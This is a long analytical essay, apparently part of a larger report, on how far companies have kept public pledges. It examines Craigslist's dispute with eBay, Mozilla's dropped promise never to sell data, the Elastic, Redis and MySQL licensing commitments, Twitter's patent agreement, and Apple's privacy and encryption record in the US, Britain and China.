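The staggered board kept eBay from electing a director. Previously all three seats were elected together, and a shareholder could put all its votes behind one candidate, so anyone with more than a quarter of the shares was certain of a seat. With one seat elected at a time, the majority wins every election. Chandler accepted this measure because Craigslist had a sensible reason to keep a competitor out of its board meetings. There was evidence that eBay had passed Craigslist's confidential financial figures to the people planning Kijiji.

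### What the court said about profit

Newmark and Buckmaster said the poison pill protected Craigslist's culture of public service. They feared that after they died their heirs would sell to eBay, which would then charge for much more. Chandler wrote that he admired their wish to serve communities, but that a for-profit company was the wrong vehicle for purely philanthropic ends when other shareholders wanted a return. Craigslist's directors, he wrote, had to promote its value for shareholders. He rejected the use of a poison pill to defend a policy that "clearly, and admittedly" did not seek to maximize the company's economic value.

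The ruling was much narrower than that passage, which taken alone seems to make Craigslist's whole way of doing business unlawful. eBay had challenged only the three measures, and never asked the court to make Craigslist charge for listings. Courts review defences against shareholders, such as a poison pill, more strictly than ordinary business decisions such as prices. Pricing decisions need only a rational link to long-term value, and Chandler himself suggested one for Craigslist. Free listings attract a huge audience that employers and estate agents willingly pay to reach.

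The two men had not seriously tried to prove that link at trial, although Buckmaster did testify that the company's success rested on its mission. Their frankness about not wanting to maximize profit hurt their case. Other directors could learn from this to describe a principle as a business strategy, whether or not they see it as one. Outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether a company would keep its commitment if doing so stopped helping the business.

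*Corporate Purposes in a Free Enterprise System*, a law review comment, criticises the court for relying on shareholder value. Chandler could have relied on other grounds. He found that Newmark and Buckmaster had adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing, and that it would not have achieved their stated aim because it had no effect on when Craigslist's culture might change. That depended on how long the two men kept control. But he also made the duty to shareholders part of his reasoning.

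Newmark and Buckmaster could keep their policy because they had a majority of the votes. Chandler wrote that they were "perfectly able" to preserve the culture as long as they remained majority shareholders, and that if they had been the only shareholders, "there would be no one to object". Craigslist bought back the shares of eBay, the shareholder that had objected, in 2015. It has since started charging for more types of listing, including cars, but has not introduced banner advertisements. Its refusal to sell advertising space counts as kept, though it was always more a policy of the owners than a formal promise to users.

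The ruling did not resolve their worry about what would happen after their deaths. Heirs who inherit a majority stake may want the money. Becoming a public benefit corporation, once Delaware allowed it, would not have stopped heirs from selling. Giving the shares to a foundation addresses that problem more directly.

### Mozilla takes back "never will"

The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns Mozilla Corporation, which develops Firefox, so no founder's heirs can sell it. But the corporation's income comes largely from Google, which pays browser makers and phone companies to make its search engine the default. Mozilla gets 85% of its US revenue from its deal with Google, according to *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus dans le cercueil* (Belfiore, 2026). The foundation depends on the same money indirectly. Mozilla reported that in 2023 the foundation received $7.8 million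 in donations and grants and $18.6 million in royalties, mainly from Mozilla Corporation.

Firefox competed partly on privacy. On its website, Mozilla used to answer the question of whether Firefox sold people's personal data with "Nope. Never have, never will." The answer ended, "That's a promise," according to Forrester's *Firefox goes off brand*. Mozilla deleted this answer in late February 2025, when it introduced formal terms of use for the browser. The new terms appeared to give Mozilla a broad licence over anything people typed or uploaded through Firefox.

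Two days later, on February 28, Mozilla's *An update on our terms of use* (2025) explained that some laws define selling data more broadly than most people do. California's privacy act, for instance, includes making personal information available to another business in exchange for money or "other valuable consideration". Mozilla said it still did not sell data "in the way that most people think about" it. But it shared some data with partners to make Firefox "commercially viable", including for optional ads on the new tab page and for sponsored suggestions in the search bar. It said it removed identifying details, combined many people's data, or used technical measures to protect privacy.

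The legal concern was real, but it does not fully explain why Mozilla deleted its promise. California's law does not treat properly anonymised or aggregated data as personal information, so Mozilla could have kept the promise if all the data it shared met that standard. The deletion suggests that Mozilla's lawyers were not sure all the data did. Mozilla could also have made a narrower promise, such as never to give anyone data that identifies a user. Instead it replaced "never will" with a statement about what it does now.

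Many users were angry. Mozilla's forum post about the changes drew 146 replies, and Forrester thought it understandable that some people saw a broken promise. One reader, commenting on the Linux news site LWN's notice *Terms of use and privacy changes for Firefox* (2025), argued that the wider legal definitions should have led Mozilla to stop sharing data instead of changing its wording. A technology writer quoted in the notice doubted that Mozilla was "going evil" but called the change clumsy at best.

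Mozilla narrowed the licence but did not restore the promise. The revised terms limit the licence to "doing as you request with the content you input in Firefox" and give Mozilla no ownership of that content. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Firefox clarifies data licensing rights over user input* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms, and attributed it to the backlash.

Mozilla's promise about data is best classed as narrowed, because the terms changed but its handling of data apparently did not. Mozilla still says that it does not sell personal data in the ordinary sense, but it no longer promises that it never will.

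Firefox is open source, so its users could in theory respond as the Spanish editors did. One LWN reader suggested LibreWolf, an existing fork, and another hoped that Debian, a free operating system, would distribute a fork instead of Firefox. The threat of a fork is weaker for Mozilla than it was for Wikipedia, because a small group of volunteers can maintain an encyclopedia article by article, but a browser needs constant security fixes and a large paid staff. Firefox's forks rely on Mozilla for most of that work, so users who switch to one escape Mozilla's terms but still depend on Mozilla's survival.

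### The cost of depending on Google

Google's payments may not last. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. He later refused to ban its payments for default placement, partly because a ban would harm companies such as Mozilla. Belfiore puts these payments at more than $26 billion a year across all partners. In July 2026 the Justice Department asked an appeals court to overturn Mehta's refusal, arguing that restoring competition in search should take priority over side effects on other markets.

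Mozilla responded that without the payments it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). An engine is the part of a browser that turns a page's code into what people see. Mozilla argued that its departure would deprive users of a privacy-minded browser and give large technology companies more power over the internet (TechCentral.ie, 2026). That may well be true, but Mozilla, founded to keep the web open, has gone to court to defend payments from a company that a judge has found to be an illegal monopolist. The Justice Department and Google both asked to argue the appeal as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so the appeal was still undecided at the start of that month.

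There is no public evidence that Google asked Mozilla to weaken its privacy promises, and Firefox blocks much of the tracking that online advertisers rely on. Google's influence is probably less direct. Mozilla could lose most of its income through one court ruling, so it needs other income quickly, and the easiest thing for a free browser to sell is advertising, which works better with data. One LWN reader wondered how much the data sharing could be worth when Google supplied 85% of the revenue. Another replied that courts might soon cut that 85% to zero. Mozilla has not said that this was why it changed its wording, but the threat gave it a strong reason not to rule out other sources of income.

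Nonprofit ownership protected Mozilla from a sale and from shareholders' demands, but it could not replace Google's money, which Mozilla could not afford to turn down. The Wikimedia Foundation loses about ten dollars when an average donor stops giving in protest, and no donor is large enough to threaten its survival. At Craigslist, Newmark and Buckmaster could afford to turn money down because they had many small customers and low costs.

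## Elastic, Redis and MySQL: promises about software licences

An open-source licence, such as the one Mozilla uses for Firefox, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute a program. In 2018, Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, and Redis, which makes a database of the same name, promised to keep using such licences for future versions. Elastic broke its promise in 2021 and Redis in 2024. Oracle made a similar promise about the database MySQL in 2009 but limited it to five years, and MySQL has remained open source for much longer.

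### What a licence fixes and what it leaves open

A company generally cannot withdraw an open-source licence from a version already released, but if it owns the copyright, it can release the next version on any terms it likes. A promise to keep future versions open is therefore a pledge like any other, and the old version's licence does not enforce it.

Outside programmers normally own the copyright in the code they contribute, which complicates a change of licence. Many companies ask them to sign a contributor agreement, which either transfers the copyright or lets the company license their code as it chooses. Elastic used such an agreement. Contributors who sign one usually give up any power to block a later change of licence.

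How much a company needs these agreements depends on the licence. Under the GPL, which MySQL uses, anyone who distributes a modified version must release it under the GPL too, and only the copyright owner can sell exceptions. Permissive licences, such as Elasticsearch's Apache 2.0 and Redis's BSD, let anyone build the code into a product with stricter terms, as long as they keep the original copyright notices.

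Redis could therefore change its terms without asking the more than 700 people who had contributed code. jrtc27 (2024), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, pointed out in *Redis is no longer free software* that Redis had added a file to meet the BSD licence's requirements. Another reader objected that the file did not show which code was licensed from whom.

### Elastic and Amazon

Shay Banon released Elasticsearch in 2010 and co-founded Elastic two years later. The company gave away the core program under the Apache licence and kept the code for some additional features, called X-Pack, private. In February 2018 it announced that it would publish the X-Pack code alongside the open-source code, under its own, more restrictive licence.

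Banon assured users that the restrictions would not spread. "All existing Apache 2.0-licensed code maintains the same license, nothing changes," he wrote in Elastic's *Doubling Down on Open* (2018). He also wrote, "We will remain an open source company."

The first sentence might have covered only existing code. Elastic soon made a broader promise, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, later quoted in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*. Elastic wrote that it had not changed the licence of any Apache code in Elasticsearch or its companion products Kibana, Beats and Logstash, "and we never will".

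Elastic later faced complaints on its forum about moving a feature that outsiders had helped to develop from the Apache licence to Elastic's own licence. In the thread, *Vector Modules going Apache->XPack License (despite community help)*, the company replied that the feature was still experimental, that relicensing a finished feature this way would not be right, and that it had never done so.

In January 2021 Elastic changed the licensing of all of Elasticsearch and Kibana. From version 7.11, users could choose between Elastic's own licence and the Server Side Public License (SSPL). The SSPL requires anyone who offers the program as a service to publish the code of the software they use to manage that service. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, had not approved the SSPL, as Elastic conceded in its *License Change Clarification*.

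Elastic's target was Amazon, which had sold Elasticsearch as a ready-to-run cloud service since 2015, as the Apache licence allowed. In Elastic's *Amazon: NOT OK*, Banon complained that Amazon had used the Elasticsearch name without permission and that its chief technology officer had wrongly announced the service as a collaboration. Banon had taken out a personal loan to register the trademark in 2011.

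Banon also argued in Elastic's *Doubling down on open, Part II* that cloud companies selling the program without contributing to it diverted money that would have paid for its development. He added that most users would notice no change, because more than 90% of new downloads were already of the free version under Elastic's own licence.

AWS replied, "We didn't make them do anything." It linked to nine changes it had submitted to Elasticsearch and said it had made more than 230 contributions in 2020 to Lucene, the search library that Elasticsearch depends on. Amazon had contributed, but nine changes to Elasticsearch are not many for a company selling it around the world.

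According to AWS, Elastic added a footnote to its old promise explaining that "circumstances have changed". Some circumstances had changed by then. In 2019 Amazon had begun distributing its own package of Elasticsearch with free replacements for some of Elastic's paid features, and Elastic had sued over the trademark. But Amazon's service was more than two years old when Elastic made the promise. Elastic also described itself in 2021 as "a successful company and leader in the market", so competition with Amazon seems to have been a stronger motive for breaking the promise than survival.

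Amazon responded by forking version 7.10, the last under the Apache licence, and launched the fork as the OpenSearch project in April 2021. It also renamed its cloud service, and Amazon and Elastic settled the trademark case in February 2022.

In August 2024 Elastic added the AGPL as a third licence option for the Elasticsearch and Kibana source code. This approved open-source licence requires anyone who lets people use a modified version over a network to offer them its code. FOSS Force quotes Banon as "literally jumping up and down with excitement" at being able to call the products open source again. Banon did not accept that the 2021 change had been a mistake. His announcement, discussed in Willison's *Elasticsearch is open source again*, credited the change with clearing up the confusion between the two companies' products.

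Elastic's return was only partial, because it had promised to keep the Apache licence, which imposes fewer conditions than the AGPL. It did keep the Apache code in Beats and Logstash under that licence, but it broke its promise for the two most important of the four products.

### Redis promises "always"

Redis is a database that stores data in a computer's memory, where programs can reach it quickly. Salvatore Sanfilippo created it, and Redis Labs, now called Redis, sponsored its development. In August 2018 the company put new restrictions on some add-ons, and many people thought it had restricted the database too. Redis (2018) answered them in a post about the database's licence: "It is BSD and will always remain BSD." Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, gave the same assurance on his blog.

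The company later broke its word over a grievance it already had when it made the promise. In the same post, it complained that cloud providers had for years sold services based on open-source code they had not developed, such as Redis.

In March 2024 Redis ended BSD licensing from version 7.4 onwards, after fifteen years, as Willison (2024) noted in *Redis Adopts Dual Source-Available Licensing*. Users had to choose between the SSPL and the company's own licence, neither of which was open source. The company nevertheless told developers in its announcement that "in practice, nothing changes". Socket, a software security company, reported that contributors were incensed. Sanfilippo had stepped back from the project four years earlier.

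Within days the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, launched a fork called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Microsoft stayed with Redis and signed an agreement for its cloud service.

In May 2025 Redis added the AGPL as a licence option, starting with Redis 8 (The Stack, *Redis reverts to open-source*, 2025). Sanfilippo, who had rejoined the company five months earlier, argued for the change, though he found that colleagues had long been discussing it. He said the company made the change because the SSPL had "failed to be accepted by the community" (antirez).

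Redis's database is open source again, but releasing it under the AGPL did not keep the company's promise that it would "always" be BSD. In a 2018 post, Redis said it was moving its add-ons away from the AGPL partly because some large companies did not allow their developers to use it. Those companies could have relied on the BSD promise but could not necessarily use the AGPL version. Redis also noted in the post that the AGPL does not stop cloud providers from selling software as a service. That mattered less to Redis by 2025, because Amazon and Google could offer Valkey instead.

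### When a fork is a remedy

Both forks gave users a maintained version under the old licence, which was much of what Elastic and Redis had promised. They also gave cloud companies, the main target of the new terms, a way to keep offering the software. Elastic and Redis may well have returned to open source partly because their restrictions no longer kept large competitors out, but neither has given that reason.

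But a fork needs someone willing to pay for it. Some of the world's richest companies backed OpenSearch and Valkey to protect services they already sold. If a small firm had changed the licence of a program that no cloud company sold, its users would have had the same legal right to continue the old version, but perhaps nobody to fix its security flaws. Wikipedia's Spanish editors could manage with a spare computer and a university's server, but a widely used database needs paid engineers.

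Users of OpenSearch also had to consider whether Amazon might later change the licence, as Elastic had done. Amazon had promised to share control of the project with its contributors, and in 2024 it transferred OpenSearch to a foundation within the Linux Foundation. Valkey started under the Linux Foundation. Neither project's licence now depends on one company's promise, though both projects still depend on companies to pay most of their programmers.

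### Oracle's ten commitments on MySQL

Oracle agreed in April 2009 to buy Sun Microsystems for about $7.4 billion. Sun owned MySQL, the largest open-source database. Oracle was the largest database seller, with 43% to 49% of the market by revenue. The European Commission worried that Oracle would neglect or close a cheap competitor to its own products, and opened an in-depth investigation that September.

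On December 14 Oracle published ten commitments, which *Europe welcomes Oracle concessions on MySQL* (Bicheno, 2009) reproduced in full. In the fourth, Oracle promised to "make subsequent versions of MySQL, including Version 6, available under the GPL". It would also release an improved free edition whenever it released an improved paid one. It would spend more on MySQL's research and development in each of the next three years than the $24 million Sun had spent in its latest financial year. Other commitments protected the makers of storage engines, modules that plug into MySQL and handle how it stores data. All ten would end five years after the purchase closed.

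The European Commission approved the purchase unconditionally in January 2010. Its decision, *Case No COMP/M.5529* (2010), explained that only the first three commitments, all about storage engines, were legally binding. Oracle had sent letters to eight companies pledging to write those three into its contracts. The other seven commitments, including the one about the GPL, were unilateral declarations.

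The Commission still gave those seven promises some weight because it thought open source provided "a self-enforcing mechanism". It reasoned that Oracle would need the trust of outside developers, who would watch it closely and could move to another project. It added in a footnote that it might be entitled to revoke its approval if Oracle broke its promises. Revoking approval would have been a drastic step against a merger completed years before. When Facebook gave the Commission wrong information about WhatsApp, the Commission fined Facebook but let it keep the company.

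MySQL's founder, Monty Widenius (2009), thought the commitments were far too weak and warned that after five years "the gloves are off". He wanted Oracle to attach permanent, irrevocable permissions for storage engines to each version of the code. Another critic argued in OpenLife.cc's *We scared Oracle a little* that five years was not long, since MySQL had managed only one major release in more than four years. The Commission thought five years was long enough for other open-source databases to become stronger competitors. The approval stood despite Widenius's appeal in July 2010.

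Oracle released major new versions of MySQL under the GPL in 2010 and 2013. In 2011 it began adding some features only to the paid edition, such as better handling of many simultaneous connections. The commitment allowed this because it required Oracle to improve both editions at the same time, but not to give them the same improvements. Outsiders could not easily check the promise about research spending because Oracle does not publish separate figures for MySQL.

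The commitments lapsed in January 2015. Oracle released major versions under the GPL later that year and in 2018, and a free GPL edition was still available in 2026. Widenius's worst fear did not come true, although Oracle has reserved some newer features for HeatWave, its paid cloud service. Oracle probably keeps the free edition partly because it brings in customers for the paid products and closing it would send users to competitors.

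One of those competitors is MariaDB, a fork of MySQL that Widenius had started before the sale closed. The Wikimedia Foundation moved Wikipedia to it in 2013. But companies that build MySQL into closed products often buy a commercial licence to avoid the GPL's conditions, and only Oracle can sell one for code whose copyright it owns. Calpont, a maker of storage engines, told the Commission that it was considering MariaDB but that the fork could not offer such a licence.

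The same restriction protects MariaDB's users. A private-equity firm bought the company behind MariaDB in 2024, but it cannot change the main database's licence the way Elastic changed Elasticsearch's. Much of the code belongs to Oracle, so anyone who distributes a modified version of MariaDB must keep it under the GPL.

### Twitter's promise to its inventors

In 2012 Twitter tried to write a patent promise that would survive a change of control. Engineers usually sign over the patents on their inventions to their employer, which can use them to sue competitors or sell them to someone who will. Twitter's Innovator's Patent Agreement let the company use these patents only for defence unless the inventors agreed otherwise. Messinger (2012), Twitter's head of engineering, wrote that "this control flows with the patents", so a buyer would have to respect it too.

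The promise was part of the contract that transferred the patent from the inventor to Twitter. The draft described in The Next Web's *Twitter’s Innovator’s Patent Agreement* (2012) also bound future owners and required the inventors' written permission for an offensive lawsuit. It gave inventors a power to enforce the promise that WhatsApp's users lacked over Facebook. If an owner broke the promise by suing a company, the inventors could license the patent to that company, which would undermine the case.

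The programmer Marco Arment (2012) immediately noticed a large loophole in the agreement, which he described in *Twitter's "Innovator's Patent Agreement"*. A lawsuit counted as defensive if its target had sued anyone over patents in the previous ten years, a condition many large technology companies would meet. The agreement also covered only inventions by Twitter's own employees, so it did not automatically apply to the more than 900 patents that Twitter later bought from IBM.

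Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X. His AI company xAI acquired it in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to Manuel's *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). There appears to be no public record that any of these owners renounced or reaffirmed the agreement, or that an inventor used it to stop a lawsuit. X's recent patent case against VidStream did not test the agreement, because X was the defendant. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Corp. Owes Another $67 Million in VidStream Patent Suit* (2025) reported that a judge had ordered X to pay $67 million in interest on top of $105 million in damages.

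X could stop offering the agreement to new employees at any time. The terms should still apply to patents already under the agreement, and some could remain bound into the 2030s, since patents generally last twenty years from filing. But no court is known to have ruled on whether the terms bind a later owner.

### What survived and who could enforce it

| Promise | What survived to the end of 2026 | Who could enforce it |
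| --- | --- | --- |
| Elastic: Apache code stays Apache | Old versions, Beats and Logstash; the two main products have an AGPL option | Nobody for new versions of the main products; anyone could fork the old ones |
| Redis: always BSD | Old versions; new ones have an AGPL option | Nobody for new versions; anyone could fork the old ones |
| Oracle: MySQL stays under the GPL for five years | The promise lapsed in 2015, but the practice continues | The Commission, in theory; the storage-engine promises also bound Oracle by contract |
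| Twitter: employees' patents only for defence | Apparently the terms on existing patents, though untested | The inventors |

Elastic and Redis could have given their contributors an enforceable promise. The Free Software Foundation, the nonprofit that wrote the GPL, asks contributors to some of its programs to sign over their copyright, and promises in the same contract to keep their code free. If a company put such a term in its contributor agreement and later closed the code, its contributors could sue. The company would also have to tell its investors that it had given up the option of changing the licence. Neither Elastic nor Redis gave up that option in 2018.

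## Apple: privacy and encryption

Elastic and Redis promised to keep their software open but kept the legal power to close it. Apple gave up a comparable power in September 2014, when it changed the iPhone's software so that the company could no longer unlock a customer's phone, even for police with a search warrant. Apple has kept that part of its privacy pledge ever since, despite pressure from the FBI. It has protected the data on its servers less consistently, especially in China and, since 2025, in Britain.

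### What privacy costs a seller of phones

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, set out the pledge in an open letter that month. "Our business model is very straightforward: We sell great products," he wrote, as reprinted in BGR's *This Might Be Apple CEO Tim Cook's Most Important Message Yet*. He said Apple did not build profiles from people's email or web browsing to sell to advertisers, and did not read their messages for marketing. He was contrasting Apple with companies such as Google and Facebook, though Fortune (2014) pointed out that Apple also had a service that tailored advertisements to its users.

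The promise would have cost Facebook far more than it cost Apple. Over 90% of Facebook's revenue that year came from advertising, which personal data made more valuable. Apple got more than half of its $183 billion in revenue from iPhones, and it earns the same from a phone whether or not it can read the owner's messages. Privacy may even let Apple charge more, and it can also hurt competitors. In 2021 Apple began making apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta estimated that this would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion.

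Apple therefore gave up little by making the promise, so keeping it in ordinary business is weak evidence that it would last. Governments tested the promise much harder.

### A phone that Apple cannot unlock

Before 2014, Apple extracted data from locked iPhones when police brought a warrant. When it released iOS 8, a new version of the iPhone's operating system, Apple announced on its website that it "cannot bypass your passcode" (Legal Insurrection, 2014, quoting the Washington Post).

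The iPhone encrypts its contents with keys that depend on both the owner's passcode and a secret number built into that phone's processor. Apple keeps no record of either. An attacker who copies the phone's memory to a faster computer still lacks the secret number, so they have to guess the passcode on the phone itself, where the software imposes delays after several wrong guesses and can erase the keys after ten.

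Timberg, in *Apple will no longer unlock iPhones for police*, called Apple's approach "an engineering solution to a legal quandary". On the Media's *Apple Will No Longer Let The Cops Into Your Phone* (2014) compared it to Ulysses having himself tied to a mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens. A company that cannot read its customers' data doesn't have to choose between handing it over and defying a court, because it has no readable data to hand over. WhatsApp's encryption similarly protects messages as they travel between phones.

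The change protected only data on the phone. WFDD noted that many people also back up their photos and messages to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, and Apple still held the keys to those backups. WFDD also reported that Google's next version of Android would encrypt phones by default. Google could match this feature without much harm to its advertising business because it learns about people mainly from how they use its services, not from files locked on their phones.

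### The San Bernardino phone

In December 2015 Syed Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, before police killed them. The FBI recovered Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5C, but did not have the passcode. Popular Science's *Apple Publicly Denies The FBI A Backdoor Into iPhone Owners’ Devices* reported that a judge ordered Apple to help in February 2016. Apple had already handed over its iCloud backups of the phone, but the latest was from about six weeks before the attack.

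The FBI wanted a version of iOS that would not erase the keys or impose delays, and would accept guesses electronically. Each guess takes the phone about 80 milliseconds, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in just over 13 minutes. The order exposed a gap in Apple's 2014 statement that it could not bypass a passcode, because Apple could still write software that made a short one easy to guess.

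Apple refused to write the software. Its *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) called the software "something we consider too dangerous to create" and compared it to a master key that could open hundreds of millions of locks. This was an exaggeration. Princeton CITP's *Apple, the FBI, and the San Bernadino iPhone* (2016) explained that Apple could make the software check the phone's serial number and work only on Farook's. A thief could not simply change the number in the software, because iPhones reject operating software that Apple has not digitally signed.

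Apple's argument about precedent was more convincing. The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. The government's reasoning would have applied to ordinary crimes too, and Manhattan's district attorney alone had about 175 locked iPhones. If Apple had to write the software once, prosecutors could ask for it repeatedly, and foreign governments could demand it too. Two weeks after the order, a judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar request in a drug case.

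The California court never ruled on Apple's objections. On March 21, the day before a hearing, the Justice Department said an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it told the court it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help.

Apple took a risk by fighting an order in a terrorism case in its home market. In a February 2016 Pew survey, 51% of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38% said it should not. But the refusal was good publicity for a company selling secure phones, so Apple's principles are hard to separate from its self-interest. The outcome also showed that a skilled outsider may be able to unlock a phone that Apple cannot.

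### The plan to scan photographs

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan for iPhones to check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. Many privacy advocates considered the plan a breach of Apple's pledge.

The phone would turn each photo into a hash, a short code designed to stay the same if someone resized or slightly edited the picture. It would compare this with the hashes of images that child-safety organisations had already identified. The phone's owner would not learn the result, and Apple could read it only once an account had about 30 matches. Apple's staff would then check the matching pictures and report confirmed cases to the American clearing house for such material.

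Apple set the threshold to guard against accidental matches. It cautiously assumed that one innocent photo in a million would match by chance. A person with a million photos would then have one false match on average, and would be extremely unlikely to have 30. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging any given account at one in a trillion per year.

Child-safety groups welcomed the plan. In 2020 Apple sent the clearing house 265 reports, while Facebook sent more than 20 million, so Apple was almost certainly missing many images. With the new system, Apple would also have learned less about innocent customers than companies do with the usual method of examining every photo on their servers. Some observers hoped the system would let Apple fully encrypt the rest of iCloud while still detecting the worst material.

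More than 90 civil-society groups signed a letter opposing Apple's plan to scan for child-abuse images. Critics worried most about the list of hashes, because the same system could be used to find protest leaflets or banned cartoons, and the phone's owner could not see what was on the list. Apple answered that it would use only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries, and would refuse any government that asked it to add others. But in 2016 it had argued that no court should make it create a dangerous tool. If it built the scanner voluntarily, it could no longer make that argument and would have to rely on its own willingness to refuse.

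Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers extracted the hashing software from iPhones and produced two different pictures with the same hash. Apple's estimate covered only accidental matches, but the company said a second check on its servers would catch deliberate ones.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had abandoned it. The company later told a child-safety group that scanning everyone's private files could lead to other kinds of surveillance, much as its critics had argued. Apple had nearly weakened the pledge without any court order, and public criticism was enough to stop it. But abandoning the plan left the original problem unsolved, and in 2024 victims shown in child sexual abuse images sued Apple for dropping it.

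### Britain's secret order

Apple released Advanced Data Protection in December 2022, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026). Customers who turn it on keep the keys to their backups, photos and notes on their own devices, and Apple has no copy. This closed most of the gap left by Apple's 2014 device encryption, but only for customers who turned it on. Reuters reported in 2020 that Apple had dropped an earlier plan to encrypt backups this way after the FBI objected.

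In January 2025 Britain served Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. The Washington Post revealed the order on February 7. It reportedly covered users worldwide, and the law barred Apple from discussing it. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* reports that Apple had earlier said it would withdraw services from Britain rather than weaken their security.

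Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection for new British users on February 21, 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Apple pulls end-to-end encryption in Britain*. Ten categories of data, including device backups, photos and notes, would have only standard protection, under which Apple holds the keys. Apple told customers in a notice that 15 other categories, including saved passwords and health records, would remain end-to-end encrypted, as would iMessage. It repeated that it had never built "a backdoor or master key" and never would.

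There is no public evidence that this statement is false, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Under standard protection, an iCloud backup includes either the owner's messages or a key to them, so police with a warrant may be able to read iMessages that are encrypted in transit. Apple reports that it received between 2,000 and 2,499 British warrants for customers' content in the second half of 2025. Withdrawing ADP seems to have given the government much of the access it wanted, at least to the data of people who had not already turned ADP on. Martin (2026) also concludes, in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, that Apple appears to have effectively complied.

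Openly withdrawing Advanced Data Protection was still better for customers than secretly weakening it. British users could see what they had lost, and Apple kept offering the feature in other countries.

Britain dropped its first notice demanding access to Apple data after months of negotiations with the Trump administration, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported a second notice covering only British users. A tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge that month because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in 2026. In the new challenge, Apple questions whether the law lets the government regulate the security services a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than its aim requires, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical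 capability notice* (2026).

On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The tribunal did not publish the notice's contents or decide whether it was lawful, and a full hearing is expected in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson told Martin that decisions about public safety must be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". That is a serious objection to letting Apple decide how much access the police should have, but voters could not properly judge the government's decision while ministers refused to confirm that the notice existed.

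### Chinese customers' data

Apple's largest concession came in China, where it moved customers' iCloud accounts to a new data centre on February 28, 2018. Under new laws, only Chinese companies could run cloud services for Chinese users, and they had to store the users' data in the country. Apple's partner, Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, belongs to a provincial government.

Apple also moved the encryption keys to China. Until then, Chinese police who wanted an account's contents had to go through the American legal system. According to Arab News' *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears* (2018), they could now use the Chinese legal system, in which police can issue warrants without a court's approval. Apple said it alone would control the keys and that it had argued against applying the laws to iCloud. It believed closing the service would leave Chinese customers with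 less privacy and security. Google had made a similar argument for opening its censored search site in 2006.

In 2021 The New York Times reported that Chinese state employees ran the servers and that the keys were in the same data centre. According to Hackett (2021), in *Apple’s unholy compromises in China*, the Times also found that Apple had changed its terms to make GCBD the legal owner of the data, which could shield the arrangement from American law. It further found that China had rejected the standard equipment for protecting keys, so Apple had built its own from Apple TV hardware and old iPhone software. Apple called parts of the report outdated and inaccurate, and said it had never compromised the security of its users in China.

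Apple's own figures show a marked change after mid-2017. From mid-2013 until then, it received 176 requests from China for account data and handed over no content, such as photos or emails.

| July to December 2025 | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government requests for account data | 441 | 16,809 |
| Requests for which Apple provided content | 293 (66%) | 7,845 (47%) |
| Requests that Apple challenged or rejected | 3 (0.7%) | 3,043 (18%) |

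Apple almost never challenged a Chinese request, and it provided content for two-thirds of them. The number of requests is small for such a large country, however, and the figures do not show whether they concerned thieves or dissidents. The figures also would not include any access that Apple does not know about.

### Apps and Google's payments

Apple has also removed privacy tools from its Chinese App Store at the government's request. In 2017 it took down virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide people's internet use and help them avoid censorship, and in 2024 it took down WhatsApp and Signal. In most countries iPhone users have no other easy way to install apps, so a government that wants to block an app can put pressure on a single company.

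China accounted for 1,307 app removals in 2024, but 1,131 of them were games without a required licence, according to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives a Chinese total of 196. These figures cover only formal government demands, but Hackett writes that Apple also censors apps in advance if they might displease Chinese regulators.

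Apple profits from the business model Cook criticised in 2014, because it gets a share of the revenue from advertisements that Google shows to people searching in Safari, Apple's web browser. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be Safari's default search engine, according to evidence in the US antitrust case against Google. That was about a sixth of Apple's operating profit. Cook defended the arrangement in 2018 by saying that Google had the best search engine and that Safari limited tracking. Users can also choose another search engine. The payments do not break Cook's promise about selling profiles to advertisers, but they show that Apple's pledge did not extend to giving up advertising money.

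### Market access and local law

On a cynical reading, Apple kept its pledge where privacy helped sell phones and gave way where a government controlled access to a market. China fits this reading well. It brought in $55 billion, a fifth of Apple's revenue, according to Hackett, and most of Apple's manufacturing was there. Google had much less to lose when it stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010.

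Russia fits less well, because Apple had few phone sales left to protect there. It stopped selling its products in the country in March 2022, yet the number of apps it removed at the government's request rose from seven that year to 1,213 in 2025. Meduza (2026) reports that the Russian news outlet iStories believes most were VPNs. Apple may have wanted to keep its services available to existing customers.

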